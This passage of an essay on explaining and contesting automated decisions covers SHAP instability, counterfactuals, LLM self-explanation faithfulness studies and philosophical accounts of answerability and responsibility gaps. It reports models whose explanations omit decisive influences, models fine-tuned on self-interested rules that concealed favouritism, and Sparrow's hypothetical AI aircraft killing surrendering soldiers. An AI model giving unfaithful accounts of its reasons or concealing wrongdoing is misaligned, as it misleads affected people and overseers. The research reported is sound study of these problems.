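Even a bank that settles on one reference group may get different answers when it repeats the calculation. An exact calculation needs the model's average score for every combination of inputs. Ten inputs have 1,024 combinations, and the few hundred facts in the bakery's file have far more than any computer could work through. In practice, the software samples some combinations and some members of the reference group, so the result depends partly on which ones it draws.

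Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much explanations vary with the choice of reference cases. They calculated explanations five times for each case, keeping the trained model and the person's data the same but drawing a new sample of 100 reference cases each time. For a neural network on 45,000 credit records, the most important input differed in 42.9% of the pairs of runs they compared. A better sampling method reduced that to 32.0%. Results were far steadier on two smaller datasets, about German borrowers and diabetes, where the usual top input came first about 96% to 97% of the time.

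The paper opens with the case of Alice, who was refused a loan. One run listed credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the top three factors, and another listed savings, checking account and credit history. Her case comes from the German data, so it must be fairly unusual there. But Alice would receive only one list and couldn't know that another run would have produced the other.

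The shares themselves changed little between runs, so the usual measure of distance between explanations showed almost no disagreement. But many inputs had shares of similar size, and a small change was enough to reorder them. The order matters because a refusal letter typically lists a few reasons in order, without the shares. Larger samples make the results steadier but take more computing time, and one set of explanations for 9,000 people already took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on a single graphics processor. Replacing the reference group with a few typical cases made results much steadier, but it also changed what the shares meant, because they depend on that group. Hwang and colleagues recommend running the method several times and reporting how far the results vary. That would also make it harder for a lender to keep running the software until it produced a convenient list.

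Different methods also produce conflicting explanations. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of practitioners said they had encountered such conflicts in their daily work, and the paper found no principled approach that they used to resolve them.

In *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, Manuele Leonelli (2026) concludes that someone who challenges a LIME or SHAP explanation is only challenging an approximation of the model, built by a different system with different logic. This describes LIME fairly but is too harsh on exact Shapley values, which are calculated directly from the model's outputs and add up to its score. Even when these values are accurate, though, they may not answer the applicant's question.

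Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, tested whether explanations help people review a model's output, even when the explanations are imperfect. They had 37 analysts, including professional fraud reviewers, judge cases using a model's score, either with no explanation or with one of eight versions of Shapley values. Over 3,735 reviews, no version made the analysts more accurate, but explanations consistently made them more confident. If bank staff react the same way, an employee who hears the bakery owner's appeal could become surer of the refusal without having better grounds for it.

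### What would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the file that would have changed the decision, such as "with takings 8% higher, the model would have approved the loan". It does not use reference groups. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes how software finds such an explanation by searching for an altered version of the file that reverses the decision while staying as close as possible to the original. The software does not need access to the model's internals, and a person can understand the result without knowing statistics.

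Counterfactuals are also easy to check. The bank can enter takings 8% higher, and if the score falls below 0.20, the statement is true of the model. But many other counterfactuals are also true. The model might have approved the bakery if the owner had bought her premises, or if her account had been two years older. Which change is smallest depends on how the software weighs 8% higher takings against an account two years older, and someone has to choose that weighting. The bank can therefore choose among true counterfactuals much as it can choose among reference groups.

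Huang and Grote distinguish two uses of counterfactual explanations that people often confuse. A refused applicant may want to know how to get approved next time, which researchers call recourse, or may want the bank to withdraw the refusal because it was wrong. A counterfactual suits recourse, since a bakery owner who learns that 8% higher takings would be enough can plan for that. It is much less helpful for challenging the refusal. If the bank had attached another bakery's debts to her file, a letter about her takings would give her no hint of the mistake.

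They propose letting applicants run a limited number of their own queries on the model. The bakery owner could request the score with the figures from the quarters affected by roadworks replaced by those from the same quarters a year earlier. If the model returned 0.17, she would know that the roadworks had made the difference between approval and refusal. A loan officer could then judge whether the roadworks should have affected the decision.

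### Whether the decision was wrong

Explanations sometimes reveal model behaviour that looks clearly wrong. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) give the example of a LIME explanation in which asking for a larger loan raises an applicant's chance of approval. Most people would expect the opposite and conclude that the bank should reconsider. They prove that even when the applicant's intuition is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere among similar applications, not that the error affected this applicant.

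Suppose a counterfactual explanation tells the owner that a bakery with takings 50 euros higher would have got the loan. Two businesses that similar should surely receive the same decision, so the model has treated at least one of them wrongly. But the mistake may be approving the other bakery. Since most models make some errors, the bank can admit to one and still defend the refusal. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for a few facts that are enough to determine the model's decision.

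They identify other evidence that should, by the lender's own standards, persuade it to reverse a decision. One kind is a wrong entry in the file, if correcting it would change the outcome. Another is a relevant fact that the model never considered, such as the roadworks, which the owner knew about without any explanation from the bank.

The remaining kind comes from training the model again. Suppose the bank trains ten models on the same records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting values. All ten predict defaults about equally well, but six refuse the bakery and four approve it. Whichever decision is right, meaning only that it fits the facts on file and the level of risk the bank accepts, at least four of the ten models get it wrong. If the bank picked its model at random from such a group, it had at least a 40% chance of picking one that misjudged her. The bank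 could reply that it has good reason to think its own model is better than the others. If all ten models refused her, the test would reveal nothing, because a fault in the records might have affected them all.

Freiesleben and colleagues propose that lenders tell applicants how much equally good models disagree about them. This would help an applicant who thinks a refusal was mistaken more than a list of the most influential inputs would.

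### Asking a language model why

Now suppose the bank has a large language model read the file and write "refuse". The owner asks why, and the model writes a clear paragraph about weak takings. This is a self-explanation, because the same model made the decision. A chatbot that answers questions about another model's score of 0.31 had no part in producing that score and has only the information the bank gives it. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that language models in this role can distort even a faithful explanation by leaving things out or inventing causes.

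In early tests of self-explanations, researchers asked a model a question, then asked it again with a hint towards one answer, such as a remark that a teacher thinks the answer is A. If the hint changed the answer but the model's explanation did not mention the hint, the explanation had left out a decisive factor. Turpin, Michael and colleagues reported such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Chen, Benton and colleagues reported them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Even a detailed explanation may therefore be incomplete.

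Hints mislead newer models less often, so these tests have less to measure. The tests also catch omissions without measuring how useful a typical explanation is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether explanations help predict what a model will do. A model read a description of, say, a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. A second model then predicted the first model's answer about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers took the similar cases from real datasets, and each differed from the original in at most two facts.

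Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If the second model guesses correctly 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, it has gained 10 of the 30 points available, or 33%. A gain of zero means the explanation did not help, and a negative gain means it misled the second model.

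Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases. On average, every model's explanations helped predict its answers, with gains from 11.0% to 36.5%. The gain was largest for predictions about diabetes, at 42.8%, and smallest for moral dilemmas, at 6.0%. Some of the shortfall arose because some models answered inconsistently. With Qwen3-32B, for example, even a perfect guesser could have reached only 77.8%.

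Some explanations were badly misleading. In 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, depending on the model, all five guessing models were wrong after reading the explanation. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it preferred not to intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved. In a task about predicting people's incomes, explanations misled more often when the two cases differed in education or occupation, but no more often when they differed in race, sex or age, so hidden prejudice was not the main cause of the failures there.

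If these results carried over to lending, the bakery owner would be right to read the model's explanation, because it would probably help her predict how the model would treat a slightly different bakery. But explanations only help on average, and if hers were misleading, she couldn't tell from reading it.

### Whether a model has access to its own reasons

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that self-explanations can be faithful except by luck. They argue that a language model produces an explanation by the same process as any other text and has no record of how it arrived at its answer, so it cannot report on that process. They add that asking for an explanation can itself change the answer, so the model may explain a decision it would not otherwise have made.

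The best evidence that models have special information about themselves comes from a further experiment by Mayne and colleagues. They replaced each self-explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. If a model had no special information about itself, the substitute should work just as well. It worked slightly worse in all five families, by between 1.7 and 4.3 percentage points. The Gemma models had an advantage of 1.7 points even though they write no private reasoning before answering, but other models might owe their advantage to such reasoning, which they can consult when they explain themselves.

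This makes it hard to argue that models have no access to what drives their answers, but their access looks small. The substitute explanations from other models achieved gains of 28.0% to 33.2%, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations, so they provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Given the case and the answer, another capable model would have guessed most of what a self-explanation conveyed. This fits Anthropic's finding that Claude can describe only a small part of its processing.

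Herrewijnen and colleagues also distrust the tests. Language models can change their answers because of a missing comma, and they sometimes keep the same answer after researchers delete every word that should have mattered. Either can make an explanation look better or worse than it is. Mayne and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using realistic cases, though a model's random inconsistency still counted against its explanations. Their models had no obvious motive to mislead, and the researchers leave open whether the results would hold for a model that was trying to hide its reasons.

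### Testing and training self-explanations

The owner could ask the model for a prediction that someone can check, such as what would have to change for it to approve the loan. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models this way. Each model classified a text, for instance a film review as positive or negative. The researchers then asked the model to edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change, and had it classify the edited version. If the answer changed, they counted the edit as a faithful explanation.

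Larger models did much better, with the share of successful edits rising by 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. This doesn't prove that larger models have better information about how they reach their own answers. Changing "wonderful" to "dreadful" in a film review would change almost any competent reader's answer, and a model can make that edit by understanding reviews. The owner would still benefit, because she would learn of a change that works and the bank could confirm it with one run of the model.

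Kalyvas and colleagues also tried asking the models to identify their main reasons before making the edit. The edits became smaller and matched more closely the passages that people had marked as important, but they changed the models' answers less reliably. The instruction had made the explanations more plausible and less faithful. If a bank told its model to give reasons as a good loan officer would, the explanations in its letters might also become more plausible and less faithful, and customers would probably be pleased with them.

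Developers may be able to train models to explain their answers more faithfully. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, illustrate their method with a question about Jordan, who stays late to finish a colleague's report. A model might answer that Jordan wants to be helpful, but if the researchers add that Jordan stayed late "secretly", it might answer that Jordan wants to take the credit. A faithful explanation would then mention the added word. During training, the researchers rewarded a model for mentioning an insertion that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that had not.

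Researchers trained two small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and measured the correlation between whether an insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The correlation was near zero before training. After training, it was 0.536 for the Llama model and 0.404 for the Qwen model for randomly inserted words. For hints about what someone believes, the paper reports 0.664 and 0.607, but it gives the same two figures for a different training method, so one pair may be a mistake. That other method taught the models to predict whether an insertion would change their answer. They became good at predicting this but still failed to mention the insertion in their explanations.

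Training on one kind of influence carried over poorly to another. After training on random words, the Llama model reached a correlation of only 0.178 on hints, and the Qwen model showed no such transfer. The training also relied on records of which insertions had changed the original model's answers. As Cheah and colleagues acknowledge, the trained models may have shifted their answers to fit those records, which would raise the scores without making the explanations more honest. Even if a bank could train its model to report when an applicant's postcode had changed the outcome, it could not assume that the model would also report being influenced by the applicant's spelling.

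Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, and judging them partly by whether they help people act. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. The bakery owner might read that weak takings make default more likely, find the argument sound and spend a year raising her takings. If the model refused her because she rents her premises, she could apply again and be refused again.

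## What it takes to answer for an action

Even a true explanation of the 0.31 would give the bakery owner only a cause, as a fallen branch is the cause of a power cut. The loan officer had offered weak takings as a reason why refusing was right, and had to defend that reason when the owner brought up the roadworks. Philosophers call people answerable when others can properly ask them for such reasons and they owe a reply.

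### Being answerable and being to blame

The philosopher Angela Smith bases moral responsibility on answerability. In her definition, which Kropf (2026) quotes in *Should Care Robots Answer?*, a person is responsible for something if they are "an appropriate target, in principle, of requests for justification" about it. Such a request makes sense because the action reflects the person's own judgement of the reasons for and against it. The bakery owner can ask the officer to justify the refusal, but not to justify having a cold. David Shoemaker, whom Tigard (2021) follows in *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, similarly describes an answerable person as one who could say why they did one thing instead of another.

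People who are answerable for an action are often not to blame for it. An officer who turns down a hopeless application is answerable for the refusal and can give good reasons for it. Even an officer whose reasons are poor may not deserve blame, for instance if someone had given them a false file.

Kropf extends the idea with an example. A robot bumps into a nurse, Ben, who bumps into a patient, Eva, who spills hot coffee and hurts herself. Eva did not see the robot, so she asks Ben to explain, and he clears himself by telling her what happened. Kropf argues that if people were answerable only for what they did on purpose, Eva would need Ben's answer before she had any right to ask for it.

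The story shows that people may ask before they know whether anyone acted for a reason, but not that Ben owes Eva a justification in Smith's sense, since his stumble expressed no judgement. (Maximilian Kiener's strict answerability is the bolder claim that people can owe an answer without being at fault.) The difference matters for machines because building something that people can sensibly question is much easier than building something that had reasons for what it did.

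### Who may ask

Since Aristotle, accounts of responsibility have mostly focused on whether the person who acted had control and knew what they were doing. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, adds the person affected by the action, the "responsibility patient", to whom the agent owes an answer. A judge who lengthens a sentence on the advice of an inscrutable program doesn't fully know what they are doing and can't give the explanation that the prisoner is owed.

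People less directly affected may also have a claim to an explanation. Kropf thinks the other residents of a care home can ask why a nurse hurt someone, because they depend on the same nurse, though the injured person has the stronger claim. Coeckelbergh would also let people ask on behalf of those who cannot.

On this view, explanation software exists to help the person who has to answer. Coeckelbergh assumes that only humans can give reasons, so the bank's model needs to be only transparent enough for an employee to explain the decision. The employee has to pick out what the applicant needs to know but doesn't have to list every cause, since nobody expects that of people explaining their own decisions either. Some machines, such as those used in high-frequency trading and missile defence, act so fast that the question "Why?" always comes too late. Coeckelbergh asks whether society should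 allow so much automation in such cases.

### What an answerer needs

Philosophers have no agreed list of requirements, but four recur in their arguments about machines. A person or machine that answers for an action needs its own reasons, since a spokesperson who reads out someone else's reasons is only passing them on. Others must be able to challenge it and expect a reply. It must be able to change what it does when the challenge is good. Many writers also think it must have something to lose if it answers badly.

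| | Reasons of its own | Open to challenge | Able to change | Something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No: a person chose 19 degrees | No | Only if someone turns the dial | No |
| Image classifier | No: its outputs have causes, but it weighs no reasons | No: people can only test it on other images | Only if developers retrain it | No |
| Fluent chatbot | Disputed | Yes, in the sense that it replies to objections | Within a conversation; lasting change usually takes a developer | No, on the usual view |
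| Company | Yes for its policies, no for a learned score | Yes | Yes | Money, licences, reputation |

The chatbot is harder to judge than the thermostat or the classifier because, unlike them, it can write a justification and respond to objections. But the justification may not match what produced its output, and the chatbot may yield to a bad objection as readily as to a good one. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes an argument by the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn on whether a chatbot can lose anything. They argue that listeners can keep a speaker honest by trusting it less after a falsehood, but only if losing their trust is bad for the speaker, and that nothing can be bad for chatbots because they have no interests.

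Having something to lose is probably not essential to answerability. A loan officer on the last day before retirement still owes the bakery owner an honest answer. Having something to lose matters more for accountability in Bovens's sense, in which the actor may face consequences.

The company does best, but it has no reason of its own for the score of 0.31. It can acquire a reason for the refusal by having an employee with authority read the file, consider the roadworks and decide whether the bank should refuse. If the employee still refuses, the bank has a reason it can state and defend, but only if the employee was free to approve the loan when there was no good reason against it. Coeckelbergh would add that even then it is people who answer for the refusal, since an organisation's responsibility traces back to human beings.

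### Machines as answerers

Kun compares people affected by AI with the barons of England before 1215, who had weak or no means of questioning the king, discussing his conduct or punishing him. Kun argues that in too many cases people have no better means of dealing with today's AI. Magna Carta gave the barons such means by letting them elect 25 of their number to watch over the king. Any four of the 25 could bring him a complaint and demand redress, and all 25 could enforce it with arms.

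One of Kun's examples comes from Houston, where the school district used a company's algorithm to rate teachers by their students' progress on standardised tests. The ratings affected pay and dismissals, but neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software calculated them. The teachers won in court about a decade after the district introduced the software. Secrecy was part of the problem, as it was for Eric Loomis, so someone may have been able to explain the ratings.

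People most often leave out discussion. Kun's example of accountability done well is an outside audit of the hiring company pymetrics, but even there the auditors requested information and reached a verdict without a debate in between. Some writers would leave the judging to customers, who can stop buying a bad product. Kun likens this to a king who tells the barons to move out of England if they think he plunders too much. The bakery owner could go to another bank, but that bank might use the same model.

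Tigard notes that people deal with devices every day but hardly ever with their developers. He proposes "technological answerability", the capacity of a device to recognise a demand for an answer and respond. He argues that unanswered questions leave people cut off from the world around them, and that better-designed devices could reduce this. He does not claim that a machine can be answerable in the full human sense, or that people ought to hold machines responsible.

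Kropf goes further and argues that care robots are already answerable in a limited way. He divides answerability into a subjective part, the actor's reasons for acting, and an objective part, the quality of the answer. A good answer is sincere and appeals to standards that other people could accept. A patient who says she hurt someone because hurting people is fun may be sincere, but she doesn't appeal to a standard that others could accept. A nurse who says "I have no idea" also answers poorly. If he adds that he meant no harm and is sorry, many people would refrain from blaming him, even though he broke a standard of care.

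In Kropf's main example, a robot called NAO leads a discussion in a care home and gives away personal information about a resident, Tom. The disclosure harms Tom as much as if another resident had made it, so Kropf thinks Tom can demand an explanation from NAO. Kropf counts the programmed priorities and learned patterns that lead NAO to one action over another as the functional equivalent of reasons. NAO's standards come from the people who built it. Kropf has real difficulty only with sincerity, because a robot cannot vouch for what it says as a person can. He suggests it may still be sincere in a minimal sense if its statements reliably reflect its internal processes.

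That minimal sense is close to what researchers call faithfulness, and tests of language models give no reason to assume it. NAO might say "I'm sorry, Tom", one of Kropf's suggestions, because a developer stored the phrase for such occasions. Tom would then learn nothing from the words about why the robot spoke. He would also want to know whether it will happen again, and he needs that answer from someone who can change the robot's settings.

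Kropf rejects the view that robots cannot be answerable because punishing them is pointless. He replies that the pointlessness of punishment is a reason not to blame them, and that Tom can ask for an explanation without intending to blame anyone. He is right about this, but the functional equivalents of reasons that he finds in a care robot also exist, in a much simpler form, in a thermostat. He therefore needs to say how much more than this a machine must have to be answerable.

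*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) argues that the everyday practice of holding people responsible requires only a modest kind of moral agency, which some robots could have if they reliably followed moral rules. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) disagrees, arguing that an autonomous system includes the people who design and use it, that only those people can appreciate moral reasons, and that demands for answers should go to them.

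### When a chatbot makes a promise

Some kinds of speech, such as assertions and promises, commit the speaker to the listener. If a friend tells you that the bank opens on Sundays, they are answerable to you if it doesn't. If they promise to mow your lawn and don't do it, you can complain, but a stranger normally can't. Löhr argues that chatbots produce both assertions and promises although nobody is answerable for them, and calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

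One reply is that the company speaks through the chatbot. Several philosophers defend versions of this view, and Löhr accepts it for simple transactions, so if you order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and socks arrive, Amazon owes you the chocolate. He thinks the view fails for a more advanced assistant that keeps learning after the sale. He imagines an Alexa 2.0 whose manual warns that it may need a year to get to know its owner. The owner tells it to turn the oven on at six and comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and explain that the device is still learning. In another example, the assistant promises to buy a new product as soon as it goes on sale but doesn't, and Amazon cannot find out why.

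Löhr concludes that no person or company owes the owner an answer for these particular failures. People must then either widen the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which he prefers, or accept that chatbots do not really assert or promise anything. He says the second choice would leave people without words for what chatbots do, because every available word implies a speaker with commitments.

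He concludes too quickly that Amazon owes nothing because it lacks control. A baker whose oven breaks still owes the customer the promised wedding cake, or at least an apology and a refund. Likewise, a company that sells a device able to say "I promise" can be held to the promise, much as a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice. The shortage of words is also less serious than he suggests, since people have long said that a clock tells the time without thinking it owes them the right time.

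Part of the argument still holds. Someone who talks to an assistant all day may feel that the assistant itself let them down, and a form letter from Amazon would not fix that. This may be a reason for companies to stop their assistants from making promises.

### Agents that give and demand accounts

Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in accountability by giving accounts and demanding them. They imagine robots delivering supplies, clearing debris and rescuing casualties under a human operator after an earthquake. A delivery robot takes a detour to let a rescue robot through, runs into an obstacle that is not on its map and arrives hours late, by which time the wounded are in much worse condition.

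The operator asks the delivery robot why it did not take the direct route and the rescue robot why it was in the way, and both have good answers. The operator then asks why the delivery robot did not request a new aerial map. It replies that its rules allow a request only when the mission is important enough and the map is at least a day old, and this map was two hours old. The operator lowers the age limit to one hour for earthquakes and sends a drone with the urgent supplies.

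The operator also has the mapping drones fly more often and postpones their maintenance. Several drones stop working a few days later. This time a supervisor questions the operator, who turns out not to have consulted a maintenance technician. A new rule requires that consultation in future.

To take part in such exchanges, an agent must already have recorded what it knew at each decision, which options it considered and what happened afterwards. It then has to select what the questioner can use, because few people could read the whole record. Cranefield and Oren also want agents to answer "what if" questions, such as what the robot would have done under a different rule. An agent that demands accounts must work out, among other things, when an inquiry is worth the effort and how to prevent a repeat without burdening every other agent with administrative work. Cranefield and Oren treat most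 of this as open research and suggest a shared simulation in which teams could test their solutions.

The robots meet several of the requirements for answering for an action, since the operator can challenge them and they change their behavior in response. But the crucial exchange works because someone had written down the rule about the age of the map, which the robot could cite and the operator could amend. The bank's model has no such rule for the 0.31.

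### Whose reasons a model gives

Even if a language model cites a reason, one can still ask where that reason came from. In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) changed a model's training and instructions to see how its stated reasons changed. They treated the model as a "proxy actor", examining its reasons as if it were giving an account, without claiming that it is a moral agent.

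The researchers began with rules of thumb about fairness and cheating from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset drawn largely from Reddit discussions, and used another AI model to write a self-interested counterpart to each rule. With a little extra training, they made two versions of each of three mid-sized open models, one trained on the original rules and the other on the self-interested ones. They then tested these versions and the unmodified models on 100 dilemmas about whether to reveal or conceal something, such as a partner's secret debts or an unfair appointment at work. Some were also instructed to favour honesty and fairness, and others to favour the opposite.

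Two researchers sorted a sample of the stated reasons without knowing which version had produced them. These are the results for Meta's Llama model, with about 20 answers in each condition:

| Version and instruction | Main kind of reason given |
|---|---|
| Untouched, no added instruction | Rules or policy 40%, moral principles 40% |
| Trained on self-interested rules, no added instruction | Self-interest 85% |
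| Trained on self-interested rules, told to be honest and fair | Moral principles 100% |
| Untouched, given the opposite instruction | Self-interest 85% |

In one case about favouritism, the original model chose to reveal that executives had intervened. The version trained on self-interested rules chose to report that the investigation had found no issues, and explained that this would avoid damaging the company's reputation.

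The other models moved in the same direction to different degrees. After the self-interested training, Qwen still gave moral reasons about 70% of the time, while Pixtral gave self-interested ones about 65% of the time but was often incoherent. The study's self-interested training scenarios were 2.3 times as long as the others, so their style may have had some effect. The study is also inconsistent about which choice is harmful, since its design treats keeping a confidence as safe but its results treat concealment as the failure. Neither problem explains why one added instruction was enough to replace Llama's reasons.

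A loan officer may also repeat the bank's preferred reasons, but the officer can object to them, remember objecting and tell a court about it later. When an instruction makes a model give only moral reasons, a forum learns more by questioning whoever wrote the instruction than by questioning the model. Nguyen and colleagues similarly place accountability with the people who choose a model's training data, train it further and configure it for use.

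They also argue that a stated reason is useful evidence even if it is unfaithful, because a forum judges the account an actor offers. This holds for their own purpose of tracing a pattern of reasons back to training or instructions, but less well for a single decision, where a manager would compare the officer's stated reason with the file. The models trained on self-interested rules also tended to state their position most explicitly. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a clear and consistent defence of a harmful act is harder to contest than a muddled one, which prompts further questions.

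### The Edinburgh mediator

The Making Systems Answer project took a more modest approach. According to the University of Edinburgh, the philosopher Shannon Vallor and the computer scientist Michael Rovatsos brought together philosophers, legal scholars and computer scientists to help organisations answer for what their systems do. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) describes the project's software, a chatbot that mediates between an organisation and a person harmed by an automated decision.

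In one real case, Kathryn, who has endometriosis, was receiving opioids in hospital when a staff member told her, without explanation, that she would get no more. She later discovered that a program had given her a high risk score for addiction because it had counted her sick dogs' prescriptions as hers. The hospital used the score, another company sold the program, and the state, pharmacies and other healthcare providers supplied the data, but she had no way to make any of them answer for what happened.

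With the mediator, the conversation would go through three stages.

1. **Explanation.** Kathryn asks why her treatment stopped and how the program calculated her score. The chatbot replies from information that the hospital has given it, and she can point out anything that is wrong. If it has no answer, it asks hospital staff or the program's developers.
2. **Action update.** Kathryn asks the hospital to change the decision. Staff check the disputed prescriptions and decide whether to restart her treatment. If they do, the chatbot explains the new decision. If a change is impossible, too costly or too late to help, the conversation moves on.
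3. **Remedy.** Kathryn can ask for something to make up for the harm, such as money or a promise to change the program. The chatbot may pass on an offer, which she can accept, refuse or negotiate.

The prototype matches what Kathryn types to a list of expected requests, each linked to an action. If she says the information is wrong, or asks for a person at any stage, it connects her to a member of staff. Using a list keeps the prototype from inventing reasons as freely as a large language model might, but also limits it to questions that someone prepared for.

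Keküllüoğlu and colleagues held preliminary conversations, interviews and focus groups with people in health, finance and government, because a patient with a wrong diagnosis and a rejected mortgage applicant need different answers. They do not report what the participants told them, and they had not yet run workshops with companies and developers. Their test of the prototype is a worked example in which the hospital cooperates.

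Kathryn's case suits the mediator well because the mistake was a false entry that staff could check. If all the prescriptions had been her own, the chatbot could have told her how many there were and how the program counted them. She would still have needed a doctor to weigh her illness against the count and explain why it justified leaving her in pain.

Even a helpful mediator could make that doctor harder to find. Tigard acknowledges a similar worry about his own proposal, which is that machines that answer may deceive people and remove them from decisions. A patient who gets a polite reply within seconds may not realise that no one at the hospital has considered her complaint. A company could also use the chatbot to wear people down until they give up.

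Keküllüoğlu and colleagues' rules for handing over a case amount to a reply to this objection, though they do not discuss it directly. The chatbot has a list of the organisation's roles and who fills them, so it can find someone Kathryn could not have found alone. Staff decide on any changes to her treatment, and they take over if she rejects an offer.

The reply depends on whom the organisation puts on the list. If the hospital lists only staff who can apologise but cannot restart a prescription, Kathryn will reach a person but still have no one to answer her. The hospital would have to list someone who can overrule the score, and tell her that person's name.

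## Whether opaque systems leave harm with no one responsible

Kathryn's hospital can name a doctor to restart her prescription, but that can't undo the days she has already spent in pain. Someone is probably responsible for that pain, since a careful check would have shown that some of the prescriptions were for her dogs. Suppose instead that her records had been correct and everyone involved had worked carefully, but the program had still scored her as a likely addict because of a pattern it had learned. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for this kind of harm.

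### Matthias's argument

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The manufacturer's manual explains to the operator what a machine will do, and this passes control of it to the operator. A candle's manual is unwritten, but everyone knows what candles do, so people who burn their house down with one are responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected it.

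No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. One of his examples is a Mars vehicle that films the ground it crosses, stores an estimate of how difficult each stretch was, and uses these estimates to steer. It then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not command this, and the programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle relied on experience it had gathered after landing. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and it runs into a small child.

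His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and knew the relevant facts.
2. The people who make and use a learning machine cannot predict or control what it does in a particular case.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. So for some of the harm that learning machines do, nobody is responsible.

The conclusion is troubling only if someone ought to be responsible. Matthias also describes a Mars vehicle that does not learn, which a technician steers into a hole during a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Nobody is responsible for that loss either, and society bears it. He thinks learning machines are different because people will use them everywhere, so cases with no one responsible will multiply until they threaten both morality and the law of liability. He doesn't expect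 people to give the machines up, since simpler ones cannot do the same work.

The premise about control fits some systems better than others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument as holding that the less people can control or intervene in what a technology does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. The argument is most convincing for machines that keep learning in use, such as a group of lifts that adapts to a week-long conference on the 34th floor and then has to adapt back. These lifts learn by trial and error, so errors are part of how they work. The bank's loan model stopped changing when its training ended, so the provider can test the exact version the bank uses. Matthias would still apply the argument to it, because he regards all neural networks as black boxes whose contents people can only infer from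 tests. But the bank is in a much better position than the manufacturer of a lift that has been adjusting itself for a year.

### A weapon that kills surrendering soldiers

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) gives the best-known example of this problem. An aircraft controlled by an advanced AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The AI identified the soldiers correctly, but it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, or that the killings would frighten other soldiers. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

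The programmers are to blame if they were careless. But they may have warned the army that the system could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience will make choices that they neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow says that blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after they have grown up and left home.

The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, but Sparrow thinks this is true only when the weapon is merely unpredictable. An officer who orders artillery fire, for example, accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the people they kill. If a machine really chooses its own targets, Sparrow thinks the officer would be punished for a choice the officer did not make or control.

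The last candidate for responsibility is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that nothing can be responsible unless people could punish it, and that punishment requires a capacity to suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages or lock it up, but this would only be punishment if the robot's suffering moved people as a human being's does. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would not avoid risking a soldier's life. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument. Sparrow compares the machines he has in mind to child soldiers, who make enough of their own decisions to escape their commander's control but understand too little to bear responsibility for them.

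Sparrow draws a stricter conclusion than Matthias, that armies should not use autonomous weapons at all. He argues that a war can only be just if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. Otherwise, he says, an army treats its enemies like vermin, and their families never learn who decided to kill them or why. Requiring a person to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expects armies to drop the requirement as battles speed up and enemies learn to cut the radio link to the operator.

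Matthias's argument applies to any learning machine that people cannot predict, but Sparrow's applies only to machines with something like aims of their own. The bank's model has no aims, so by Sparrow's reasoning the bank is responsible for mistaken refusals, just as an officer who fires artillery is responsible for shells that hit the wrong people.

### Choosing to use an unpredictable machine

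That comparison suggests an objection to Matthias. The bank cannot predict each score, but it knows that some will be misleading, and it has full control over its choice to use the model anyway. Similarly, someone who lets a bad-tempered dog loose in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, even though they did not know which child it would bite.

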